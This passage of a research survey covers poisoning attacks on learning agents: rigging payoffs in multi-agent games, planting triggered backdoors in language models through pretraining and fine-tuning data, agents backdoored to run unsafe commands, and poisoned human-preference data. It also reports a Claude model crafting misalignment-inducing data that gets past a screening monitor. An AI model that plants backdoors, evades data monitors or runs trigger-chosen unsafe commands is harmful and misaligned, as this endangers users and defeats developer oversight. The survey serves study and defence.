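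The recipe fails if the target already gives a player the worst possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, a designer may want one player to choose rock and the other paper. The first player then loses every round, and the designer can't make any other action look worse than losing. Ma and colleagues solve this by making the target look better than it is and shrinking the change over time. The losing player's apparent loss at the target is 0 in the first round, 0.75 after 1,000 rounds and 0.96 after ten million, compared with a true loss of 1. If the players' regret over T rounds grows like √T, the best guarantee for the total cost is of order T^(3/4). The players are slow to settle on the target. In one simulation, they chose it in 88% of ten million rounds.

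### Steering players with payments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to Optimal Equilibria*, consider a less powerful mediator, who can pay players extra but can't take anything away from them. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 5 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 10 to each hunter if both hunt it, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so the hunters can get stuck hunting hares.

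The mediator promises 6 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag now earns 10 together or 6 alone, compared with 5 for hare, so both hunters learn to hunt stag. Once both do, the mediator has nothing to pay because neither hunts alone.

For more complicated games, the mediator pays each player a small bonus for following the target, plus compensation that gives the player's choice the same consequences as if everyone else were following the target. A larger bonus speeds up learning but costs more. If the players' regret grows like √T over T rounds, the best bonus makes both the average payment and the average distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4). Leaving out constants, the total payment over a million rounds is about 32,000. Zhang and colleagues also proved that in some games no fixed total budget is enough, however large.

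This method requires the mediator to see each player's whole strategy, including what the player would do in situations that didn't arise. A mediator who sees only the moves players make can still steer them, but the guaranteed rate drops to T^(−1/8). The promised payments may also have to grow with the number of rounds, because some apply only in situations that rarely occur. In most of the games the researchers tested, a constant promise of at most 8 was enough.

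To keep players at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium using payments alone, the mediator must keep paying. Suppose the players choose such an outcome in nearly every round, and one of them could earn g more per round by switching. The mediator can't penalise switching, so the player's regret after T rounds is at least about gT minus the payments it has received. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so the payments must add up to about gT. For each prisoner, g is 1, so keeping both silent for a million rounds would take payments of about two million. The redesign changed payoffs by about 90,000 in total, because it could also make betrayal look worse.

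Zhang and colleagues apply the same point to a game where two players each gain 1 by choosing the same action and lose 1 by choosing different ones. To make choosing different actions an equilibrium, a mediator must pay each player at least 2 in every round. They use this to prove that a mediator can't always steer players to a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, with total payments that grow more slowly than the number of rounds. This becomes possible if the mediator can also recommend actions to the players.

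The mediator also needs to know the players' payoffs in advance. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) removes this requirement by using payments to find out how much each player prefers one action to another. The bound on the number of rounds needed is polynomial and quadruples when the permitted error is halved. But sublinear payments aren't always enough. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) studies a mediator who influences players partly through signals about a hidden state of the world, and concludes that steering in all such games requires constant payments.

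### When changing only rewards or only actions fails

In games with several steps, an attacker that must keep average rewards within their original range may fail even if it can lower them. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* proves this for Markov attacks, which respond only to the current situation.

The single-agent two-room task showed that the attacker has to keep lowering the high reward in the right-hand room forever if a left turn sometimes leads there. The shrinking change used in rock-paper-scissors doesn't help, because it only breaks a tie.

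An attacker who can only override actions cannot always punish an agent for deviating from the target. Suppose the target gives one agent a reward of 0.1, the lowest in the game. Whatever action the attacker substitutes when the agent deviates, the agent gets at least 0.1, so deviating never looks worse than obeying.

An attacker who can change both rewards and actions can overcome these limits, as with a single agent. The paper's mixed attack makes any agents with sublinear regret follow the target policy with a sublinear amount of tampering, even if the attacker knows neither the environment nor the agents' algorithms. The target policy must give every agent a positive reward, so that a lower reward is possible.

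### Editing the log before anyone learns from it

For agents that learn offline, reward poisoning is also training-data poisoning. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a linear program to find the smallest total change to the rewards that makes the target action dominant for every agent. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm, as long as agents never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other agents do.

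Suppose a log of the prisoner's dilemma contains 100 records of each of the four combinations of actions. To make silence better by 0.01, the attacker has to raise a prisoner's loss from betraying a silent partner from 1 to 2.01 and lower the loss from staying silent against a betrayer from 5 to 3.99. Each change is 1.01 per record, and the attacker has to make both changes for each prisoner, so the total change is 4 × 100 × 1.01 = 404.

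The attacker could halve this cost by making only the first change. Mutual silence would then be an equilibrium, but so would mutual betrayal, because a prisoner who stayed silent while the other betrayed would still lose 5 instead of 4. So the agents might learn either equilibrium.

The attacker can leave after making these changes, unlike someone who redesigns live play, but the total change required grows with the size of the log. With 10,000 records of each combination, it would be 40,400.

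The attacker can save effort by editing the rarest records. To make betraying a silent partner look worse than mutual silence, it can lower the average payoff recorded for betrayal or raise the average for mutual silence. If the log contains ten records of such betrayals and 1,000 of mutual silence, changing the betrayal records takes one-hundredth of the effort.

Editing a log and redesigning a game are the same mathematical problem when rewards are not random and the log covers every combination of actions equally. But players in a redesigned game receive the new payoffs, while players who learn from an edited log still play the original game, with false beliefs about its payoffs.

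### Making the target the only equilibrium

Making an action dominant requires data on every combination of actions, because the attacker must make the action look best against anything the others might do. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, showed that two-player zero-sum games need less. If Row's reward is R and Column's is −R, the attacker only has to ensure that

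R(a₁, π₂) + ι ≤ R(π₁, π₂) ≤ R(π₁, a₂) − ι,

where π₁ and π₂ are the target actions, a₁ and a₂ are any alternatives, and ι is a small positive margin. Neither player can then gain by switching alone. These conditions involve only combinations in which at least one player takes its target action. With ten actions each, that is 19 combinations instead of 100.

In a zero-sum game, this rules out a second equilibrium, though in most games it wouldn't, as with the prisoners. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give Row the same reward, so Row's target action can earn at most that reward against any equilibrium strategy for Column. When Row plays its target action, every alternative action for Column gives Row more, so Column has to play its own target action. The same argument applies to Row.

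The target is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. This is looser than a Nash equilibrium: players' choices may be coordinated, but no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Uniqueness matters here because no-regret learners can settle on a coarse correlated equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

For example, in matching pennies, Row wants the two coins to match and Column wants them to differ. Suppose the log gives these average rewards for Row:

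| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Row shows tails** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker wants both players to show heads. Row already has no reason to switch, but Column would gain by showing tails. The attacker can prevent this by raising the top-right entry to 0.51, a change of 1.01 per record. With 100 records for each combination, the total change is 101.

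Wu and colleagues tested their linear program on random rewards with these averages. With 100 records per combination, its average cost was 99.5, compared with 198.4 for the earlier dominant-strategy attack and 250.5 for a simpler attack that sets the target's reward to 0 and the relevant alternatives to 1 and −1. The figure of 198.4 is about what one would expect from changing each player's rewards separately. If one number determines both players' rewards, as in the table, raising the top-right entry to 0.51 is enough to make heads dominant for both.

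#### Why uncertainty raises the cost

Because averages from a small log are unreliable, a careful learner may consider every game whose rewards lie within some radius ρ of the recorded averages. The attacker doesn't know which of these games the learner will use, so it has to make the target the only equilibrium in each of them.

In matching pennies, the true top-left reward could be ρ higher than recorded and the top-right reward ρ lower, so the recorded top-right reward must exceed the top-left one by 2ρ + ι. The cost below assumes that ρ is 1/√N, where N is the number of records per combination.

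| Records per combination | Radius | Change per record | Total change | Total without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 121 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10,300 | 10,100 |

With only four records per combination, the attack is impossible if rewards must stay between −1 and 1. The radius is 0.5, so the attacker needs two gaps of 1.01, which don't fit in a range of 2.

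For games with H steps and rewards between −b and b, Wu and colleagues proved that an attack exists if the log covers the relevant combinations and the radius is at most (b − ι)/4H. In a ten-step game with b = 1, this limit is about 0.025, which requires more than 1,600 records per combination at each step and state under the same formula. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In these games, the program applies the inequalities to Q-values, which include later rewards.

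Considering a wider range of plausible games gives a learner only limited protection, because if the range is very wide, the learner can't identify the genuine equilibrium either. Uncertainty about the rewards does prevent an attacker from making one mixed equilibrium the unique solution of every plausible game. A mixed equilibrium requires players to be exactly indifferent between some actions, and even a tiny change in the rewards alters the probabilities.

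### Misreporting payoffs to one's own agent

An agent's own owner may falsify its payoffs. An advertiser, for instance, might tell its bidding software what a click is worth and let the software learn how to bid. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) treats the choice of what to report as a game between the owners. The agents minimise regret using the reported payoffs, but each owner cares about the true ones.

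In one of their examples, Row's true payoffs are these:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 2 | 4 |

Row always does better by playing bottom. Column earns 1 more from right if Row plays top, and 1 more from left if Row plays bottom. Honest reports therefore lead Row to play bottom and Column to play left, and Row earns 2.

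Now suppose Row's owner reports a payoff of 5 instead of 1 for top and left. Under the reported payoffs, Row's best action is top against left but bottom against right, so it no longer has a dominant action. The agents' average play approaches a mixed equilibrium in which Row plays top half the time and Column plays right three-quarters of the time. Row's true average payoff rises to 3. Playing top lowers the owner's payoff by 1 each time, but it makes Column play right more often, which raises Row's payoff by 2 each time. As the reported payoff grows, the true average approaches 3.5.

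Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player with a dominant strategy has an incentive to misreport its payoffs to its own learning agent whenever it would do better by committing to a different action first and letting the other player respond. The player must also be able to misreport freely enough.

They also found incentives to misreport in games of opposing interests. A variant of matching pennies shows how this can work. Row wins 1 if the coins match. If they differ, Column wins 3 for showing heads and 1 for showing tails. In equilibrium, Row shows heads three-quarters of the time and Column half the time, so Row wins half the rounds. If Row's owner reports that matching on heads is worth only 1/3, Column's agent ends up showing heads three-quarters of the time. Row's probabilities don't change, because they depend only on Column's payoffs. Row then wins 62.5% of the rounds, while Column's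 average payoff stays at 0.75.

When both owners misreport, both can lose. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a Cournot market in which the price is 1 minus total output and each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. If both owners report their costs honestly, each firm earns 1/36. If only one owner misreports, giving a cost of 3/8, that owner's firm earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. In the equilibrium between the owners, both report 2/5, and each firm produces 1/5 instead of 1/6 and earns 1/50. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

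These owners don't need a sublinear cost, because misreporting has no direct cost for them. A mechanism that encourages people to be honest may not do so when they use learning agents. In a companion paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that owners have an incentive to misreport in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, but prefer to report truthfully in first-price auctions, where it isn't.

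### Payoffs that come in fixed amounts

Many payoffs can take only a few values, such as a win, a tie or a loss. An attacker who reports a loss of 0.75 in rock-paper-scissors would reveal the tampering. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every entry in the new payoff table to come from a given finite set.

In a two-player zero-sum game, making a target pair of actions the only equilibrium takes at least three allowed reward values, because Row's reward at the target must be higher than what Row gets by switching and lower than what Row gets if Column switches. In games that aren't zero-sum, two values are enough, since the designer can give each player the higher value for its target action and the lower value for any other action.

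Their example has these rewards for Row, and the allowed values are −1, 0, 1 and 2:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0 | 0 |

To make (1, 1) the only equilibrium, the designer has to break Row's tie between its two actions when Column plays 1. It can raise the top-left entry to 1 or lower the bottom-left entry to −1, and either change has a cost of 1. If the entries could be any number, a change of 0.01 would be enough, and so would any smaller change. No solution would then have the lowest cost.

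With fixed amounts, there is a smallest change to the payoffs that works, and Han and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding it. The algorithm tries each allowed value for the target's reward. For each one, it sets every other entry separately to the nearest allowed value that satisfies the inequalities.

The restriction matters less if the designer can randomise during live play. In Ma and colleagues' method, the designer makes a player's loss average 0.75 by reporting a loss of 1 with probability 0.875 and a win, recorded as −1, otherwise. In their simulations, this worked almost as well as reporting 0.75 directly. The method relies on players not seeing each other's actions, since anyone who saw rock lose to scissors would notice the tampering.

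### Using the same methods to improve outcomes

A planner could use the same redesigned table that an attacker would use. The mafia boss's table helps the prisoners, who each lose 2 instead of 4. Ma and colleagues also apply their method to two farmers who share a pasture and can each graze up to 15 sheep. The price of a sheep is √(30 − total number of sheep). In equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. If each grazed 10, each would earn about 31.6, but either could then earn more by adding sheep.

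The planner leaves the payoffs unchanged when both farmers choose ten sheep and makes other choices less attractive, for example through taxes and subsidies. In simulations, both farmers chose ten sheep in 41% of 10,000 rounds and 98% of ten million. The average change to their payoffs fell from 9.4 per round to 0.5. Choosing ten sheep each raises the farmers' joint income by about 4.5 per round, so over the shorter period the planner changes payoffs by more than the farmers could gain.

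## Planting documents in a language model's training data

An attacker needs access to a log of past games to poison it. But much of a language model's training data comes from the public web, so an attacker can publish text there and wait for a developer to collect it.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions of tokens of text. Developers get most of this text by crawling the web, which means using software to download pages in bulk. They filter out duplicates and poor-quality pages, but people can't read more than a small fraction of the text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about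 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

After pretraining, developers train the model on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This later data is usually private, which makes it harder for an outsider to poison.

### Why a backdoor doesn't have to outvote clean text

A very simple language model could predict text by counting what followed each phrase in its training data. If clean documents mention a company 10,000 times, and 1,000 of those mentions are unfavourable, an attacker who adds 250 unfavourable mentions raises the unfavourable share from 10% to 12.2%. With 20 times as much clean text, the same 250 mentions would raise it only to 10.1%.

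If the attacker's 250 documents contain a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, everything the model learns about that phrase comes from the attacker, however much clean text there is. The phrase can therefore serve as the trigger for a backdoor.

A real language model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all text, rather than keeping a separate count for each phrase, so training on clean text can still disturb what it learned about the trigger. But text without the trigger doesn't directly train the model to behave differently when the trigger is present.

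### Poisoning models of different sizes with 250 documents

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. They instead tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

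The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 new passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

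The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's.

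In a set of experiments that took less compute, the researchers resumed the pretraining of a public model with 6.9 billion parameters from the halfway point, adding poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update, made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

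The backdoor was fairly precise. In a version of the experiment with entirely poisoned batches, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes caused the switch too, but this soon faded with further training on clean data. The backdoored model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages on more than 80% of prompts with the trigger, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curves they fitted to their fine-tuning results show the number of poisoned examples needed growing roughly like log log n for a dataset of n examples. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises log log n only from 1.9 to 2.4. The researchers caution that other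 equations could fit the same data.

These experiments used simple behaviours, and the largest model was small by current standards. They also didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive the training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

### An unsafe command that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in agents that operate a computer by writing commands. When the trigger is present, the agent writes an unsafe command chosen by the attacker. The attacker can add documents to the pretraining data but can't influence the later stages of training and doesn't know how the developer will carry them out.

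The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of it, or roughly 500,000 short documents. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of good answers, half of the main set about using commands.
- Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, which taught the model to favour the safer one.
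- Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that comes up in a targeted organisation's work, so the attacker needn't do anything once the agent is in use.

Hu and colleagues tested each agent on about 1,000 new prompts per trigger and ran it 32 times on each prompt. Pass@32 is the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the unsafe command at least once, and Pass@1 is the share of all attempts in which it did so. They emphasise Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives average percentages over three training runs.

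| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 after pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
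| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − p)³². With the rare string, the largest agent succeeded in 1.8% of single attempts, which would give a Pass@32 of 44%. The actual figure was 10.5%, because the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. On prompts where the agent wrote the command at least once, it did so in about 17% of attempts.

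Clean training made the backdoor more visible. After pretraining, the models seldom wrote the command because they hadn't learned the conversation format used in the tests. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and they wrote the command more often. The later stages changed the rates only slightly.

The larger models were more vulnerable even though all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poison. The exact rates are uncertain, because the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the ordinary trigger ended with Pass@32 rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

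How the poisoned documents were written made a large difference. The documents used for the table's results stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the researchers instead used sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, the final rates for the largest model were only 3.2% with ordinary text and 0.0% with the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean conversations can easily overwrite a habitual response but may leave a false belief uncorrected.

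Agents trained without poison never wrote the unsafe command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned agents wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger. Ordinary performance did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models trained with poison averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, and those trained without it averaged 58.3%. On a test of command writing after all the training, the poisoned agents exactly matched the reference answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

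### Does the number or the share matter?

Hu and colleagues also tried only 250 documents. In five runs, covering all three sizes and both triggers, the final agents never wrote the unsafe command, so 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor.

This doesn't directly contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour immediately after pretraining. Their documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with about 200 for those used by Hu and colleagues, so their 250 documents contained as many tokens as about 2,100 of Hu and colleagues' documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, three runs on the smaller models ended with Pass@32 rates of 0.1% or less, and one 4-billion-parameter run ended at 1.4%.

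Souly and colleagues' main claim is that the number of planted documents needed to produce a particular behaviour hardly depends on the amount of clean text. The closest test of this claim in Hu and colleagues' experiments is three runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string.

| Parameters | Tokens in the dataset | Poisoned share | Final Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
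| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains these results. The number is the same in every row, and the highest success rate is at the middle share. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs can differ greatly. With a poisoned share of 0.1%, the success rates of the three 4-billion-parameter agents with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The best evidence that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents is still the work of Souly and colleagues on gibberish and language switching. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for an agent's actions after full training.

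### Fine-tuning data that looks harmless

Two late-2026 results on fine-tuning small models show why inspecting training examples may not reveal what a model will learn from them.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told one of Anthropic's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. An outside attacker might not be able to practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defences.

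Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean examples can make poison more effective. In one experiment, they instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt included that name, and never for other names.

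Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so extra training time doesn't explain the change. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model associate German with the name rather than the number task. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always appear together, so the model can associate German with the task. The German then never appears in answers to ordinary questions, because they don't involve that task. The clean lists show the same task without any tendency towards German, which leaves the name as the thing to associate with it.

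They describe this with a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match with the poisoned task. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

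The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that asked for reward hacking. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned when that instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples were a fifth of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under a normal instruction.

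A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the data is added to a larger collection. In pretraining, poisoned documents are always mixed with a great deal of clean text, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tested the effect there.

### Filtering and provenance

Developers can look for poisoned documents before training. Long runs of random tokens, like those in the gibberish attack, should be fairly easy to spot. The prose documents used by Hu and colleagues would be harder to find, especially those with an ordinary trigger. Searching for a suspected trigger may also fail. Souly and colleagues describe work in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model responses to specific prompts without including those prompts in the training data.

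If an attack needs nearly the same number of documents however large the training set is, a filter has to catch almost all the documents the attacker plants. Suppose 250 are enough. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter must remove more than 90% of them, and if the attacker plants 25,000, it must remove more than 99%. The developer can't rely on adding clean text to dilute the rest.

Provenance control means tracking where text came from and favouring trusted sources over anonymous ones. It makes poisoning harder, but an attacker may still be able to get text into a trusted source, as the Wikipedia estimate suggests. Hu and colleagues recommend both filtering and provenance control but tested neither. Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested screening on a language model, but only for fine-tuning data and against an attacker with unusually good access.

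### Training on separate partitions and taking a vote

Another defence gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the documents into partitions, using a fixed rule based only on each document's content, and trains one model on each partition. The models then vote on every decision. Because each document goes into only one partition, adding one poisoned document can change at most one model's vote.

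Suppose nine models vote on whether an agent should run a command, and the result is 7 to 2 against. An attacker who added two documents to the training data could change at most two votes, making the result 5 to 4 against. Three documents could reverse it. The decision is therefore certified against two added documents, whatever their content. In general, a decision is safe from r added documents if its lead is more than 2r votes. Rewriting an existing document can count as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different partition.

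A certificate against 250 documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model into 501 partitions would leave about 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models of only 26 million parameters.

The certificate assumes that a single document can completely change a model. If it takes about 250, a defense with far fewer partitions might be useful. An attacker would need about 1,250 documents to backdoor five of nine models if it could choose each document's partition, or about 2,250 if the documents were spread evenly. These are estimates based on experiments and give no guarantee. The developer would also have to run nine models, each trained on a ninth of the data. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and none of these language-model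 studies tested it.

### Finding or removing a backdoor after training

A developer can inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger, or look for unusual strings in the model's inputs. Souly and colleagues note that real text contains many harmless oddities, which cause false alarms. An ordinary trigger may not look odd. They also cite a 2024 competition in which teams searched language models for backdoors, but the teams knew the models contained them.

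There is more evidence on clean training after the attack, but the results are mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. They then trained models directly against the planted behaviour by having them answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a larger set reduced it almost to zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

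The developer in that test knew which behaviour to correct, although the examples didn't contain the trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the clean data taught the agents to use commands but didn't address the planted command, and the backdoor survived. Souly and colleagues also report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, though Hubinger's team had planted them by fine-tuning.

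Broad misbehaviour may be easier to deal with than a backdoor because it appears without a trigger. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studied models that became misaligned after training on false facts. It found no difference in harmful content between the dataset that caused more misalignment and the one that caused less, but standard tests could still detect the misalignment after training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining on well-behaved examples left little broad misalignment in most cases. Such recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but the apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples.

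For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend a defence that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. The developer can limit the agent's permissions and have software or a person check risky commands before they run. Hu and colleagues didn't test this defence against their own attack.

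## Corrupting the human preferences behind a reward

Developers often ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Training converts the stored comparisons into a reward, so an attacker who supplies false comparisons poisons both the training data and the reward. As with other stored data, the attacker doesn't need to be present during training, but can't choose the reward that a particular answer will later receive.

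### From comparisons to a reward

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer labelled as better and y⁻ is the other one.

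Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 88 prefer the first. The best fit gives the first answer a reward about 2 higher than the second. An attacker could make the second answer score higher by reversing 39 of those 88 votes or by adding 77 new votes for the second answer. In real datasets people rarely compare the same pair twice, but the reward model generalises from similar pairs, so honest labels still limit the effect of a few false ones.

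Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally has four steps. The developer fine-tunes the model on good answers, collects comparisons, trains the reward model, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the rewards of the model's own answers. The last step usually relies on an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

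The reference model is the fine-tuned model from the first step, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the fact that the policy π that maximises the expression above satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

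The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref) and train the language model directly on the comparisons. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 2, the ideal trained model is about 7 times as likely to produce the higher-reward answer as the other when β = 1, and about 55 times as likely when β = 0.5.

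### A backdoor in the reward model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early demonstration. The attacker is an annotator hired to write prompts and compare answers. They write harmful requests that contain a secret trigger and label the more harmful answer as better. They want the trained model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger and refuse those that don't.

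They simulated this by adding the trigger to some prompts in a public dataset from Anthropic and swapping their labels. The table shows how often the resulting reward models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, gave the safer answer the higher reward.

| Poisoned share | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
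| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data took only 212 comparisons. With 10% poisoned, the smaller model was right 27% of the time on prompts with the trigger, almost exactly the accuracy that would result from reversing all of the clean model's judgments. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary test would not reveal the poisoning. Other triggers worked about as well, and choosing the most harmful conversations to poison gave little advantage over choosing at random.

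Getting the backdoor into the language model itself was much harder. The attacker generally had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to appear after PPO. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO went through the prompts twice, or if the attacker poisoned only requests about one topic, though the single-topic backdoor seldom worked on other topics. During PPO the attacker can't write the model's answers or label them, so the attack depends on the model producing harmful answers that the reward model can then reward.

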